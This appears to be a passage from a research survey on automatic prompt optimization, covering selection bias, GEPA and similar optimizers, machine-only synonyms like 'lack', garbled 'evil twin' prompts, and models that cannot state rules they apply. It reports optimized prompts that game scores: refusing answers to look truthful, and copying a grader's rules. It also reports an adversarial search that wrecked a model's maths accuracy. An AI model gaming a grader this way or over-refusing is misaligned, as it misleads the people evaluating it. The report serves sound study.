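The best score in a large set of candidates is partly luck. Suppose 50 candidates are all equally good, and each would get 70 percent of inputs right in the long run. A tester scores each one on ten items. The chance that a given candidate gets all ten right is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 percent. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

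1 − (1 − 0.7^10)^50 ≈ 0.76.

About three times in four, the tester will find an instruction that appears perfect but is right only 70 percent of the time.

The same luck can lead the tester to discard a better instruction for a mediocre one. If one of the 50 candidates were replaced with one that is right 90 percent of the time, the new candidate would have a 35 percent chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of the other 49 gets a perfect score is 75 percent, so the tester may well keep one of those instead.

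Longer tests shrink the error but don't remove it. With 50 equal candidates and 100 items each, the best score would typically be about 80 percent, and with 1,000 items about 73 percent. In real searches, testers usually score the candidates on the same items, so an easy set raises all the scores together, and some candidates really are better than others. The winner's score is still biased upwards, because the tester chose it for being high.

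The remedy is to test the chosen instruction on items that were not used to choose it. In the example, its expected score on ten new items is seven. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is needed even though the model learns nothing from the examples, because the bias comes from comparing several prompts on the same data. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. The new items can be used only once, because a tester who sees the result and then picks another instruction has started to select on the test set as well.

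Choosing a prompt with only a handful of labelled examples can reduce accuracy as well as exaggerate the score. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found about a 27 percent chance that doing so lowered accuracy by about 13 percent compared with an average prompt.

Newer methods have the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations. With only 16 validation items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score in three of ten runs, and MIPROv2 kept the first, its starting prompt.

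### High scores that miss the purpose

Testing on new items corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. One of APE's 24 successes has this flaw. The task was to write a word that rhymes with the input, as "ring" does with "sing". The winning instruction was to capitalize the first letter of the input, and it scored 100 percent because every word rhymes with itself. Four of the five instructions left after filtering worked this way. Only the fifth asked for a rhyme, and it scored 55 percent. When Zhou and colleagues added demonstrations of real rhymes to the prompt, the accuracy of the winning instruction fell to 3 percent.

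In a larger example, Zhou and colleagues generated 200 candidate instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models. They scored the candidates on 100 of the questions and tested the best on the other 717. Two trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer such as "No comment" counts as true because it makes no false claim, but it isn't informative.

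The ten best instructions selected for truth alone produced true answers to 88 to 95 percent of the test questions, but only 22 to 35 percent of the answers were informative. One of these instructions was to answer reporters truthfully but refuse any question the model considered irrelevant. With it, 95 percent of the answers were true, but only 17 percent were both true and informative. A prompt written by people produced answers that were both about 30 percent of the time, so by this measure the search had made the model less useful.

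The high truth scores held up on 717 new questions, so luck can't explain them. The instructions made the model's answers more truthful by making it decline to answer. When Zhou and colleagues selected instructions for answers that were both true and informative, the ten best scored between 37 and 44 percent on that combined measure. Adding informativeness to the score fixes much of the problem, but someone first has to notice that it was missing. People who read the instructions selected for truth alone could notice this quickly, because several include an explicit direction to refuse.

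### Learning from mistakes and past scores

APE discards bad instructions without analyzing why they failed, and it only rephrases the good ones. Two methods from 2023 give the model that writes the instructions more information.

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues introduced ProTeGi, also called APO. It runs the current prompt on some examples, collects the errors and has a model write a critique of the prompt. The model then edits the prompt to fix the problems described in the critique. If the prompt is "Reverse the input" and the model running it turns "won" into "now", a critique might point out that the prompt doesn't specify whether to reverse the letters or the meaning. The critique guides the edit, much as a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a number in ordinary optimization. ProTeGi uses beam search, which keeps several of the best prompts at each round.

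Yang, Wang and colleagues' OPRO gives the model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and prompts it to write one that would score higher. The model has to infer from the list what the successful instructions have in common, because it gets no explanation of any particular error.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, develops the use of critiques. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a language model several times, each time with a different prompt. One round works as follows:

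1. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training tasks. It records the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any feedback in words, such as the error message from a failed computer program.
2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. The program tests the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and the program scores it on a separate validation set.

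The "Pareto" in the name refers to how the program chooses which prompt to revise next. It keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation item, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and picks among them at random, favouring those that are best on more items. A prompt that is mediocre on average therefore stays in the search if it solves an item that no other prompt solves.

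The choice of which prompt to revise had a large effect. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the top prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and beam search of the kind used in ProTeGi raised it by 5.1. The top-prompt search tended to find one improvement and then use the rest of its budget without finding another.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2. It raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters rather than the prompt. That raised the average to 48.9 after 24,000 attempts at each benchmark's tasks, while GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on one of the six benchmarks, a mathematics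 competition.

GEPA's prompts look very different from the one-line instructions of 2022. One system answers questions that need several documents, and it has to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first result. Its initial prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into a page of advice that instructs the model to search for what is still missing and not to paraphrase the question. The page includes an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region. Such a prompt describes the task, but it also contains lessons from one particular model's mistakes.

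Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search's objective, looking for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt had to keep the correct description of the task and add nothing that contradicted it. Adding a few irrelevant facts, including one about honey and one about how dolphins sleep, lowered accuracy from 76 to 10 percent. In most cases, the model ended its response with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

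### Choosing which examples to test on

Most of the computation in these searches goes to scoring candidates, and much of the scoring is uninformative. If every recent prompt gets an item right, or every one gets it wrong, the item can't show which prompt is better. *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the last five recorded results for each item to classify it as easy (always right), hard (always wrong) or mixed.

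When a model revises the prompt, APEX mainly shows it current errors on mixed items, because a recent prompt solved them and another revision probably can too. APEX then compares the new prompt with the old one on about 100 items, again favouring mixed ones. It includes some items that the old prompt gets right, to catch revisions that break what already worked, and increases their share each time a revision succeeds. Scores on a set selected this way can rank the two prompts but are a poor estimate of either one's accuracy, so the final measurement needs separate test data.

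Wang and colleagues gave each method 5,000 scored answers on each of three benchmarks, which cover following precise instructions, recalling facts, and answering from a supplied document.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash, average | Gemma 3 27B, average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | 49.3 | 41.2 |
| ProTeGi (larger test sample) | 53.6 | 45.2 |
| GEPA | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| APEX | 60.5 | 48.0 |

The choice of examples could also lower the score. On the instruction-following benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.5 with the initial prompt and 52.3 with APEX. When Wang and colleagues used only hard items to revise the prompt, the score fell to 30.3. The revisions had addressed problems the model couldn't solve and made it worse at those it had been able to solve.

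### How much optimization helps newer models

Several groups have since tried GEPA on other models, so its effect can be compared across them. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen model in *p1*, and Han and Kim (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six optimizers on eight models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. Yang and Li (2026) included GPT-6 among the models in *Compile as Hypothesis*.

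| Source | Model | Task | Initial prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Questions that need several documents | 19.3 | 53.6 |
| Han and Kim | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Following instructions | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Following unusual instructions | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Competition mathematics | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Lesort and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Chess puzzles | 26.3 | 27.0 |
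| Lesort and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Chess puzzles | 31.7 | 31.5 |
| Yang and Li | GPT-6 | Financial analysis | 70.4 | 84.4 |

The gains are large on two of these tasks and small or absent on the rest. The difference depends more on whether the model was losing points for a reason that rewording the prompt can fix than on the model's age. GPT-6 is one of the newest models and gained a lot.

Yang and Li argue that optimization can fix a misread instruction or a wrong format but can't supply missing knowledge. They ran four kinds of optimizer on qwen3.8-flash and found no reliable gain. On one set of difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. On competition mathematics, the model already solved all 60 problems, so its score could not rise. The APEX results also fit this explanation. Gemma 3 answered only 9.4 percent of the factual questions correctly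 with the initial prompt, and APEX raised this only to 11.5 percent.

Gao and colleagues offer a statistical explanation for the failures. Take one question and N prompts, and let the model answer M times with each. If prompt n has a true success rate pₙ and the average rate is p̄, the expected variance of the N measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term is noise, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The second is the real difference between prompts, which the optimizer needs to detect. Suppose 16 prompts have an average success rate of 50 percent with a standard deviation of five points. With one answer per prompt, the noise term is about 0.23 and the real difference is 0.0025. Reducing the noise to the same size would take about 93 answers per prompt.

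Gao and colleagues found that the real differences between prompts were larger than the noise for instruction following but smaller than the noise for competition mathematics. Adding more questions didn't help in mathematics, because different prompts worked better on different questions and the effects cancelled out. They had more success training on just two questions whose results depended strongly on the prompt. The better of two such pairs raised accuracy on the following year's competition from 47.0 to 54.0 percent. Training on a single question gave 47.8 percent in one case and 45.0 percent in another, so two questions are close to the minimum.

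In the chess experiment, every model started with the instruction to solve the puzzle by finding the single best move. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with a method that adds rules and worked examples to the prompt. None of the six optimizers raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, and one lowered it from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. The gains seemed specific to puzzles, because three of the improved models did not play significantly better moves from ordinary opening positions.

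The evidence on whether optimized prompts also help other models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. In the chess experiment, 31 of 49 transfers between models had a positive effect on average, but the prompt that helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models worse. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that gains often fail to carry over to other benchmarks and models.

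Both large gains in the table have complications. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on the multi-document questions after GEPA and two other optimizers found prompts that led it to reason before answering. The initial prompt had told the model to output only a single JSON object, a structured format that programs can read. The optimized prompts almost always kept this requirement, yet the model wrote its reasoning before the object in 26 to 62 percent of responses, depending on the optimizer, compared with 3 percent under the initial prompt. Responses to the initial prompt were rarely formatted perfectly either, but their usual fault was a wrapper around the object, which a program can easily remove.

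The optimizers' score did not penalize the extra text. The extra text mattered because Han and Kim limited responses to 200 tokens, and between 14 and 47 percent of responses reached that limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, all the answers fitted and GEPA's score rose from 53.6 to 62.2 percent. The optimized prompt asked for a bare JSON object, and neither the prompt nor the score showed that the model was not following this instruction.

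With GPT-6, part of the gain came from learning how the grader worked. GEPA's feedback listed the points lost on each part of the marking scheme, and one section of the optimized prompt reproduced some of the scheme's rules. When Yang and Li removed that section, the score fell from 84.4 to 80.9. They attribute the rest of the gain, about ten points, to clearer instructions about the task, such as the order of the calculations. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only about 20 examples and Yang and Li also report 89.1 for the optimized prompt.

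## Instructions that work without describing the task

An instruction can make a model behave correctly without describing the correct behaviour, although people tend to assume that it does. GPT-3's irrelevant sentence about the friend's output led an executor to write in the passive, and the capital-letter instruction won APE's search for a rhyming prompt. These cases could be accidents of old models or careless scoring, but researchers have since found many such texts by looking for them, and in one experiment a model produced some itself when asked what a word meant.

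### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train it to stand for a behaviour. A model stores an embedding for each token, the vector that enters the network when the token appears in a prompt. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, and training changes only this new embedding.

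Each training example has a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. Each example also has two replies, one showing the intended behaviour and one that the model would normally give. Training adjusts the word's embedding to make the first reply more probable. Nothing in the examples explains the word, and without it in the prompt the model behaves as before.

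Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization. Sometimes they asked for synonyms. They also asked it twelve questions, such as what kind of response the word describes, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into one long instruction.

To find out whether these accounts were any good, they put each one into the prompt in place of the trained word. This is plug-in evaluation, and its score is the share of the gap to the target behaviour that the text closes:

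(x − b) / (t − b).

Here b is the measurement for the model's normal replies, t for the training examples, and x for the replies to the new prompt. For single-sentence answers, b is 42.9 sentences and t is 1.2, so a text that brings the average down to 7.0 sentences closes 86 percent of the gap. A text scores above 100 percent if it has a stronger effect than the training examples.

| Target behaviour | Trained word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
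|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the trained words. The first synonyms did much worse. The one for single sentences reached 86 percent, but the other six averaged only 15 percent.

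Some of the long descriptions are accurate. The one for single-sentence answers includes the requirement that the reply "must be a single, complete sentence". The one for wrong answers scored highest of all, but it is an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, whereas the training examples gave factually wrong answers. The score came from a model that rated how well each reply fitted the concept of a wrong answer, and it evidently gave nonsense high ratings.

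The description for "like" mentions the word as an informal filler, but also specifies a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone. The useful part, the mention of filler, may not come from Gemma's own account. Gemma's answers to the questionnaire were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini just detected this. If so, Gemma may not have been able to explain what the word meant.

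### Asking for a "lack" answer

The strangest result came from an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its suggestions included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 percent of the gap. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed a few ingredients as one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat."

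Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People find them odd or unrelated, but they produce the same kind of behaviour in a model as the trained word. Not every odd word has this effect. "Record", another word Gemma generated for single-sentence answers, barely changed the length of its replies.

Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers copied at the start. The word for frequent "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training had changed what these words did, but Gemma's definitions apparently still reflected their old meanings.

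How well a synonym describes the behaviour is a poor guide to how well it works. "Identical" closed 57 percent of the gap for short answers, although it doesn't mean "short". "Lengthy" describes long answers well but closed only 13 percent of the gap for long answers, and "detailed" made the replies slightly shorter. Long answers were hard to produce by any method, since even the trained word closed only 36 percent of the gap.

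Later experiments suggest that odd synonyms are common but don't always appear. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words in Mistral 7B. The model gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for the word for short answers, and "childlike" and "simple" for the word for answers suited to children. Its descriptions of the second word also included made-up words, such as "poornessily".

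Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a word for reckless advice about extreme sports in three newer and larger models, then asked each model 90 times what the word meant. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma's answers, such as "understand" and "lied", had nothing to do with danger. OLMo said "entity" or "object", which fits "thing", the word from which the new word's embedding started. The models could still apply the word they failed to define. Their training had included questions about whether an answer showed the trait, and they answered at least 93 percent of such questions about new examples correctly.

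In a pilot study on two smaller models, Africa and Holmes also trained words only through requests of the form "Give me a ... answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had. In 11 of 12 settings, the model could not reliably use the word to identify the behaviour in other answers. This kind of training may therefore teach a model to respond to a word without teaching it what the word refers to.

### Earlier evidence from misleading and garbled prompts

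A trained embedding is a one-word version of a continuous prompt, a series of freely trained vectors that need not match real words. One way to read such a prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the resulting text can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2, with a penalty that pulled the vectors towards one of 62 texts they had chosen, which were instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

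For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, average accuracy was 92.4 percent without the penalty and 91.9 percent with it, even though the penalty made the prompts match the chosen texts almost word for word. On three of the other four tasks, the match was at least 94 percent and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percent. These results show that a prompt's nearest words are no evidence of what it does. They don't show that continuous prompts usually read as something unrelated, because Khashabi and colleagues had to search for these prompts.

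Ordinary text can mislead in the same way. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, was right 78 percent of the time with "Are we justified in saying" between the two sentences, and just as often with "Is that grammatically correct?" in its place. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have always answered yes and scored 52.7 percent.

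The prompt still contained both sentences and called for a yes or no, which may have been enough for T0++ to recognise a familiar kind of task. Still, without demonstrations, T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. Webson and Pavlick also point out that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, since someone who understands an instruction may lack the skill to carry it out or may choose to ignore it.

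Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found garbled prompts that do the work of readable ones. They took 100 ordinary prompts, generated 100 replies to each with the open model Vicuna, and searched for another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 read the same replies and wrote a prompt that could have produced them. The distance between an original prompt p* and a substitute p is the average, over replies d to the original, of

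log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p).

The distance between two prompts is zero when both give every reply the same probability. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3 from the original. A string of word fragments ending in "stars efect" had a distance of 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's version, it found a closer prompt in about 92 percent of cases. But this measure favors prompts that match the exact wording of the replies, and most readers would call GPT-4's question the better description of the request.

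Garbled prompts are also easier to interpret than they look. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found that the last token usually leads naturally into the reply, and that some of the other tokens are keywords loosely related to the reply. About a fifth of the tokens can be removed without effect. The four researchers could identify the influential tokens fairly well, but only after seeing the reply, which someone judging an instruction in advance can't do.

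Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (*Spurious Prompts*, 2026) looked for fluent English prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A model wrote candidates based on a persona, a ritual or a style, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. They then kept the best candidates and had the model vary them, much as APE can. By a measure of similarity in meaning, the winning prompts were about as close to the task as random text.

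With Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0 percent for prompts from an optimizer that was free to describe the task. On three smaller models, they did about as well as the best of the other methods. Prompts like these can work because a mathematics problem already makes the task clear, so the prompt only has to change how the model approaches it. On difficult science questions, even prompts made mostly of gibberish worked as well as the fluent ones.

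A harder test is to produce behaviour that the question does not suggest. Batorski and colleagues got Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A on 99.7 percent of the science questions without telling it to, compared with 92.2 percent for a direct order. However, they had looked for prompts about being first, which hint at option A. When the aim was to make the model answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, a direct order worked 65.7 percent of the time and an unrelated prompt 15.4 percent.

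### Why a check may need both use and reading

Plug-in evaluation and execution accuracy both measure whether a text steers a particular executor. They don't measure whether the text describes the task, which depends on what a reader would take it to mean. Some of Gemma's accounts of its new words both steer the executor and describe the task, some do only the first, some only the second, and some neither.

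| Text | Target behaviour | Would a reader say it describes the target? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long description asking for "a single, complete sentence" | Single sentence | Yes | 98% |
| "lengthy" | Long answers | Yes | 13% |
| "lack" | Single sentence | No | 65% |
| "record" | Single sentence | No | 0% |

Someone who only wants a prompt that works can use "lack" without caring what it means. But the word is useless for checking understanding, because a reader can't tell that it produces short answers, however reliably it does. Having someone read the instruction isn't enough either, since a reader would wrongly expect "detailed" to make Gemma's replies longer.

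"Lack" arguably does describe the behaviour, loosely, because a short answer lacks content. Machine-only synonyms may often be words like this, with a faint connection to the behaviour that affects models more than people. But a reader could not infer from "lack" that the target is one sentence, and Gemma's "lack" answers still averaged almost 16 sentences.

### Whether a second model or more natural wording helps

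Testing instructions on a second model, as Chen and colleagues did, would catch some of the unrelated prompts. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8 percent with a prompt that Batorski and colleagues had found for OLMo, and 53.2 percent with a prompt found for Qwen itself.

"Lack" passes this test because it also shortened Gemini's replies. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a model from another company would be a stricter test, but even that might not be enough. Melamed and colleagues gave garbled prompts found with Vicuna to models from several companies, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies answered the original prompts. It gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) also finds that text incomprehensible to people can carry information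 across many models, which filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the remaining words. Success with a second model therefore shows that two models respond to a text in the same way, perhaps because they share associations that people don't have.

The other proposal is to penalize unnatural text during the search. Melamed and colleagues tried this by favouring prompts to which the model assigned high probability. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original prompts less well. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) also suggests that requiring natural text can hurt performance, since deleting parts of an ordinary prompt until its grammar breaks can improve the results.

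A penalty of this kind measures whether a text resembles normal English, which a false description can do as easily as a true one. It would do little against "lack", a common English word. "Give me a lack answer" is slightly ungrammatical, but so is "Give me a flattery answer", which describes its target accurately. The penalty would do nothing against "Is that grammatically correct?", a fluent question about the wrong task.

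A more direct test is to have people use the text too. A tester could show them the request for a "lack" answer with a long reply and a one-sentence reply, and ask which reply the request calls for. If they chose no better than chance, "lack" would fail as a description, even though it worked with Gemma and Gemini.

The tester also needs a score that distinguishes the target behavior from anything else the text might elicit. People would understand the long description for wrong answers and follow it by writing random words, and the original score would reward them. A judge that gave credit only for coherent answers with a factual error would show that the description is wrong.

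## Models that do a task from examples but cannot state its rule

In the 2022 benchmark, GPT-3 could do many tasks from five examples but rarely wrote a usable instruction for them. The executor, ambiguous examples or GPT-3's lack of training in following instructions could each have contributed. Later researchers removed most of these possible causes and still found models that predict well but state the rule badly. The size of the gap depends on the model, how the tester scores the rule, and whether the model states the rule in the same response as its answers.

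### Using the same demonstrations twice

To measure the gap, a tester uses the same demonstrations in two prompts, one to get outputs for new inputs and one to get the rule. The tester then applies the written rule to the same inputs. If the model predicts by following the rule it states, the two sets of answers should be nearly identical.

Liu and colleagues did this with their 48 hidden rules about items with seven attributes, each low, medium or high. For example, the answer might be yes if the first attribute is medium or high and the fifth is low or medium. The models saw 100 or 200 demonstrations, almost always enough to identify the rule, so ambiguity can't explain the wrong statements. The prompt also told the model how the conditions combine and asked it to list only the attributes that matter, with the levels allowed for each.

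Liu and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 32 held-out inputs per rule. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each cell below gives the accuracy of direct prediction, followed by the accuracy of the stated rule.

| Model | All conditions must hold | Any one is enough | At least a set number must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83 / 63 | 80 / 50 | 73 / 53 |
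| Llama 3.1 70B | 73 / 56 | 74 / 51 | 71 / 51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 / 58 | 77 / 50 | 67 / 51 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77 / 52 | 69 / 51 | 68 / 51 |

Direct prediction was 67 to 83 percent accurate, and the stated rules were 50 to 63 percent accurate. In two of the three families, the stated rules were barely more accurate than random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods input by input, because averages don't show which inputs each method gets right. With Qwen2.5-72B, only direct prediction was right on 84 inputs, and only the stated rule was right on 18. If the methods were equally accurate, these 102 inputs should split about evenly, and McNemar's test puts the probability of a split this uneven at about 1 in 40 billion. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because one bad rule can cause wrong answers on many inputs. But the other three models showed the same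 pattern, with splits of 76 to 33, 86 to 34 and 90 to 22. Depending on the model, the stated rule gave wrong answers on 32 to 39 percent of the inputs that direct prediction got right.

### Rules that list too much

No model named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, they listed between 6.6 and 7.5 of the seven or eight attributes as relevant, although at most four mattered. When they identified a relevant attribute but gave it the wrong levels, they usually allowed too many levels.

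Long lists of conditions greatly reduce accuracy because the effects of the extra conditions compound. Suppose a model finds both conditions of the example rule but adds a condition on each of the other five attributes, and each extra condition allows two of the three levels. An item whose correct answer is yes then passes all five extra conditions with probability (2/3)^5, or about 13 percent. The rule still rejects every item that should get a no, so its accuracy on a balanced test is about 57 percent. If meeting any one condition is enough, extra conditions instead make the rule answer yes to almost everything.

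An extra attribute doesn't change which cases a rule accepts if the rule allows all three of that attribute's levels and every condition has to hold. This probably explains why Qwen's rules in that family matched the target's behaviour in 6 percent of cases, even though Qwen never listed the right attributes. No other combination of model and family produced a fully equivalent rule.

The models might also have understood the rule but had trouble applying it. To check, Liu and colleagues supplied the true rule in the same format. Accuracy was between 64 and 99 percent, and always higher than with the model's own rule. When the models could reason first, it was between 81 and 100 percent. Difficulty applying a rule therefore lowered accuracy in some cases, but not to chance.

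When given a hint naming the attributes that mattered, Qwen recovered 81 percent of the rules that require every condition to hold, but none of the models recovered any rules from the other two families. Supplying the levels as well raised recovery to at least 81 percent in the two families where attributes and levels make up the whole rule. But when Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each condition, recovery fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and family, even though the demonstrations still in the prompt contradicted the wrong levels. The models seem to have relied largely on the hint without checking it.

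Asking the model to think more did not reliably help either. The accuracy of Qwen's rules for the first family fell from 63 to 54 percent when it reasoned before stating the rule, and to 56 percent when it criticised and revised a first attempt. But the prompt called for only a few sentences of reasoning, so models trained to reason at length might do better.

The gap also appeared on two older public datasets, one with a known rule and one about classifying mushrooms. Direct predictions were 65 to 96 percent accurate, compared with 46 to 67 percent for the stated rules.

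### Teaching a model to state the rule

Liu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 3,000 new rules from the hardest family, in which a fixed number of conditions must hold. They trained one version of the model only to write the rule behind a set of demonstrations, and another to both write the rule and predict outputs. They tested both versions on rules whose combinations of attributes had not appeared in training.

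| Training | Rules recovered | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| Stating the rule only | 96% | 50% |
| Stating the rule and predicting | 97% | 98% |

A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore find and state these rules almost perfectly, so the larger models' failure doesn't show that language models can't do the task. The skill also carried over to the other two families, where the jointly trained model recovered 94 and 98 percent of the rules.

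The model in the middle row, trained only to state rules, recovered almost all of them but predicted no better than chance. It evidently didn't use its ability to find the rule when it had to give a one-word answer, though training it to state rules may also have damaged its ability to predict. The two abilities appeared together only after training on both.

The result does not show whether learning to state rules improves prediction, because Liu and colleagues did not report a version trained on prediction alone, which might also have reached 98 percent. The training also covered a narrow format with only three levels and known ways to combine conditions, so it may not help with a rule about tone or grammar.

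### Early tests with simple word rules

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) had already looked for this gap in rules that anyone can state. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, contains strings of about five words or digits, labeled true or false by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The dataset has 29 types of rule.

A model could label ordinary strings correctly without using the intended rule, so Sherburn and colleagues added adversarial inputs, which are strings altered to expose a different rule. If the rule is that a string contains "paris", one altered string contains "parisian" instead. The dataset has 15 kinds of alteration, including misspelling a word, putting a space inside it, translating it and changing its capitals. It is more reasonable to expect a model to state the intended rule if it also labels these strings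 correctly.

They tested several OpenAI models with 64 examples in the prompt, half of them adversarial. For each model, they kept the three types of rule it applied best to ordinary strings, then tested it on strings altered in a way that did not appear among the examples.

| Model | Ordinary strings | New alterations | Rule chosen from two options | Rule stated freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
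| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 classified almost equally well, but GPT-4 stated the rule ten times as often. Even when given only two options, GPT-3 chose the right rule no more often than chance. Curie's 1 percent is weaker evidence of a gap between classifying and stating the rule, because Curie misclassified about a quarter of the altered strings and may not have been following the intended rules. Each model was also tested on its own best three rules, so the rules differed between models. Most of this work was finished by June 2023, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 is a reason not to treat these numbers as a fixed limit.

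Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples of the task. They first trained it on 300 ordinary classification problems and kept the ten types of rule on which it then made no errors. After training on another 500 problems with altered strings, it scored above 90 percent on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. But when asked to state the rules, it gave no correct answer in 200 attempts.

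They then trained the model on correct explanations, always leaving out the type of rule they would test. It still scored zero on seven of the ten types and above 15 percent on only one. More varied explanations and prompts with worked reasoning made no significant difference. The model found it easier to choose between two explanations, scoring above 50 percent on six types before this extra training and on nine after training on multiple-choice questions.

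There are two reasons to be cautious about the result of zero. Training GPT-3 to reply only "True" or "False" may have weakened its ability to explain anything, much as training on statements ruined prediction in Liu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3 may also have learned something narrower than the intended rules. When Sherburn and colleagues left formatting changes out of the training, the model scored above 90 percent on strings altered that way for only three of the ten types. It may have learned to handle each kind of alteration separately, in which case the simple rule did not fully describe its behaviour. Even so, GPT-3 never stated the rule, though the rule described its answers well on every kind of string it had trained on.

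### Predicting from nearby examples

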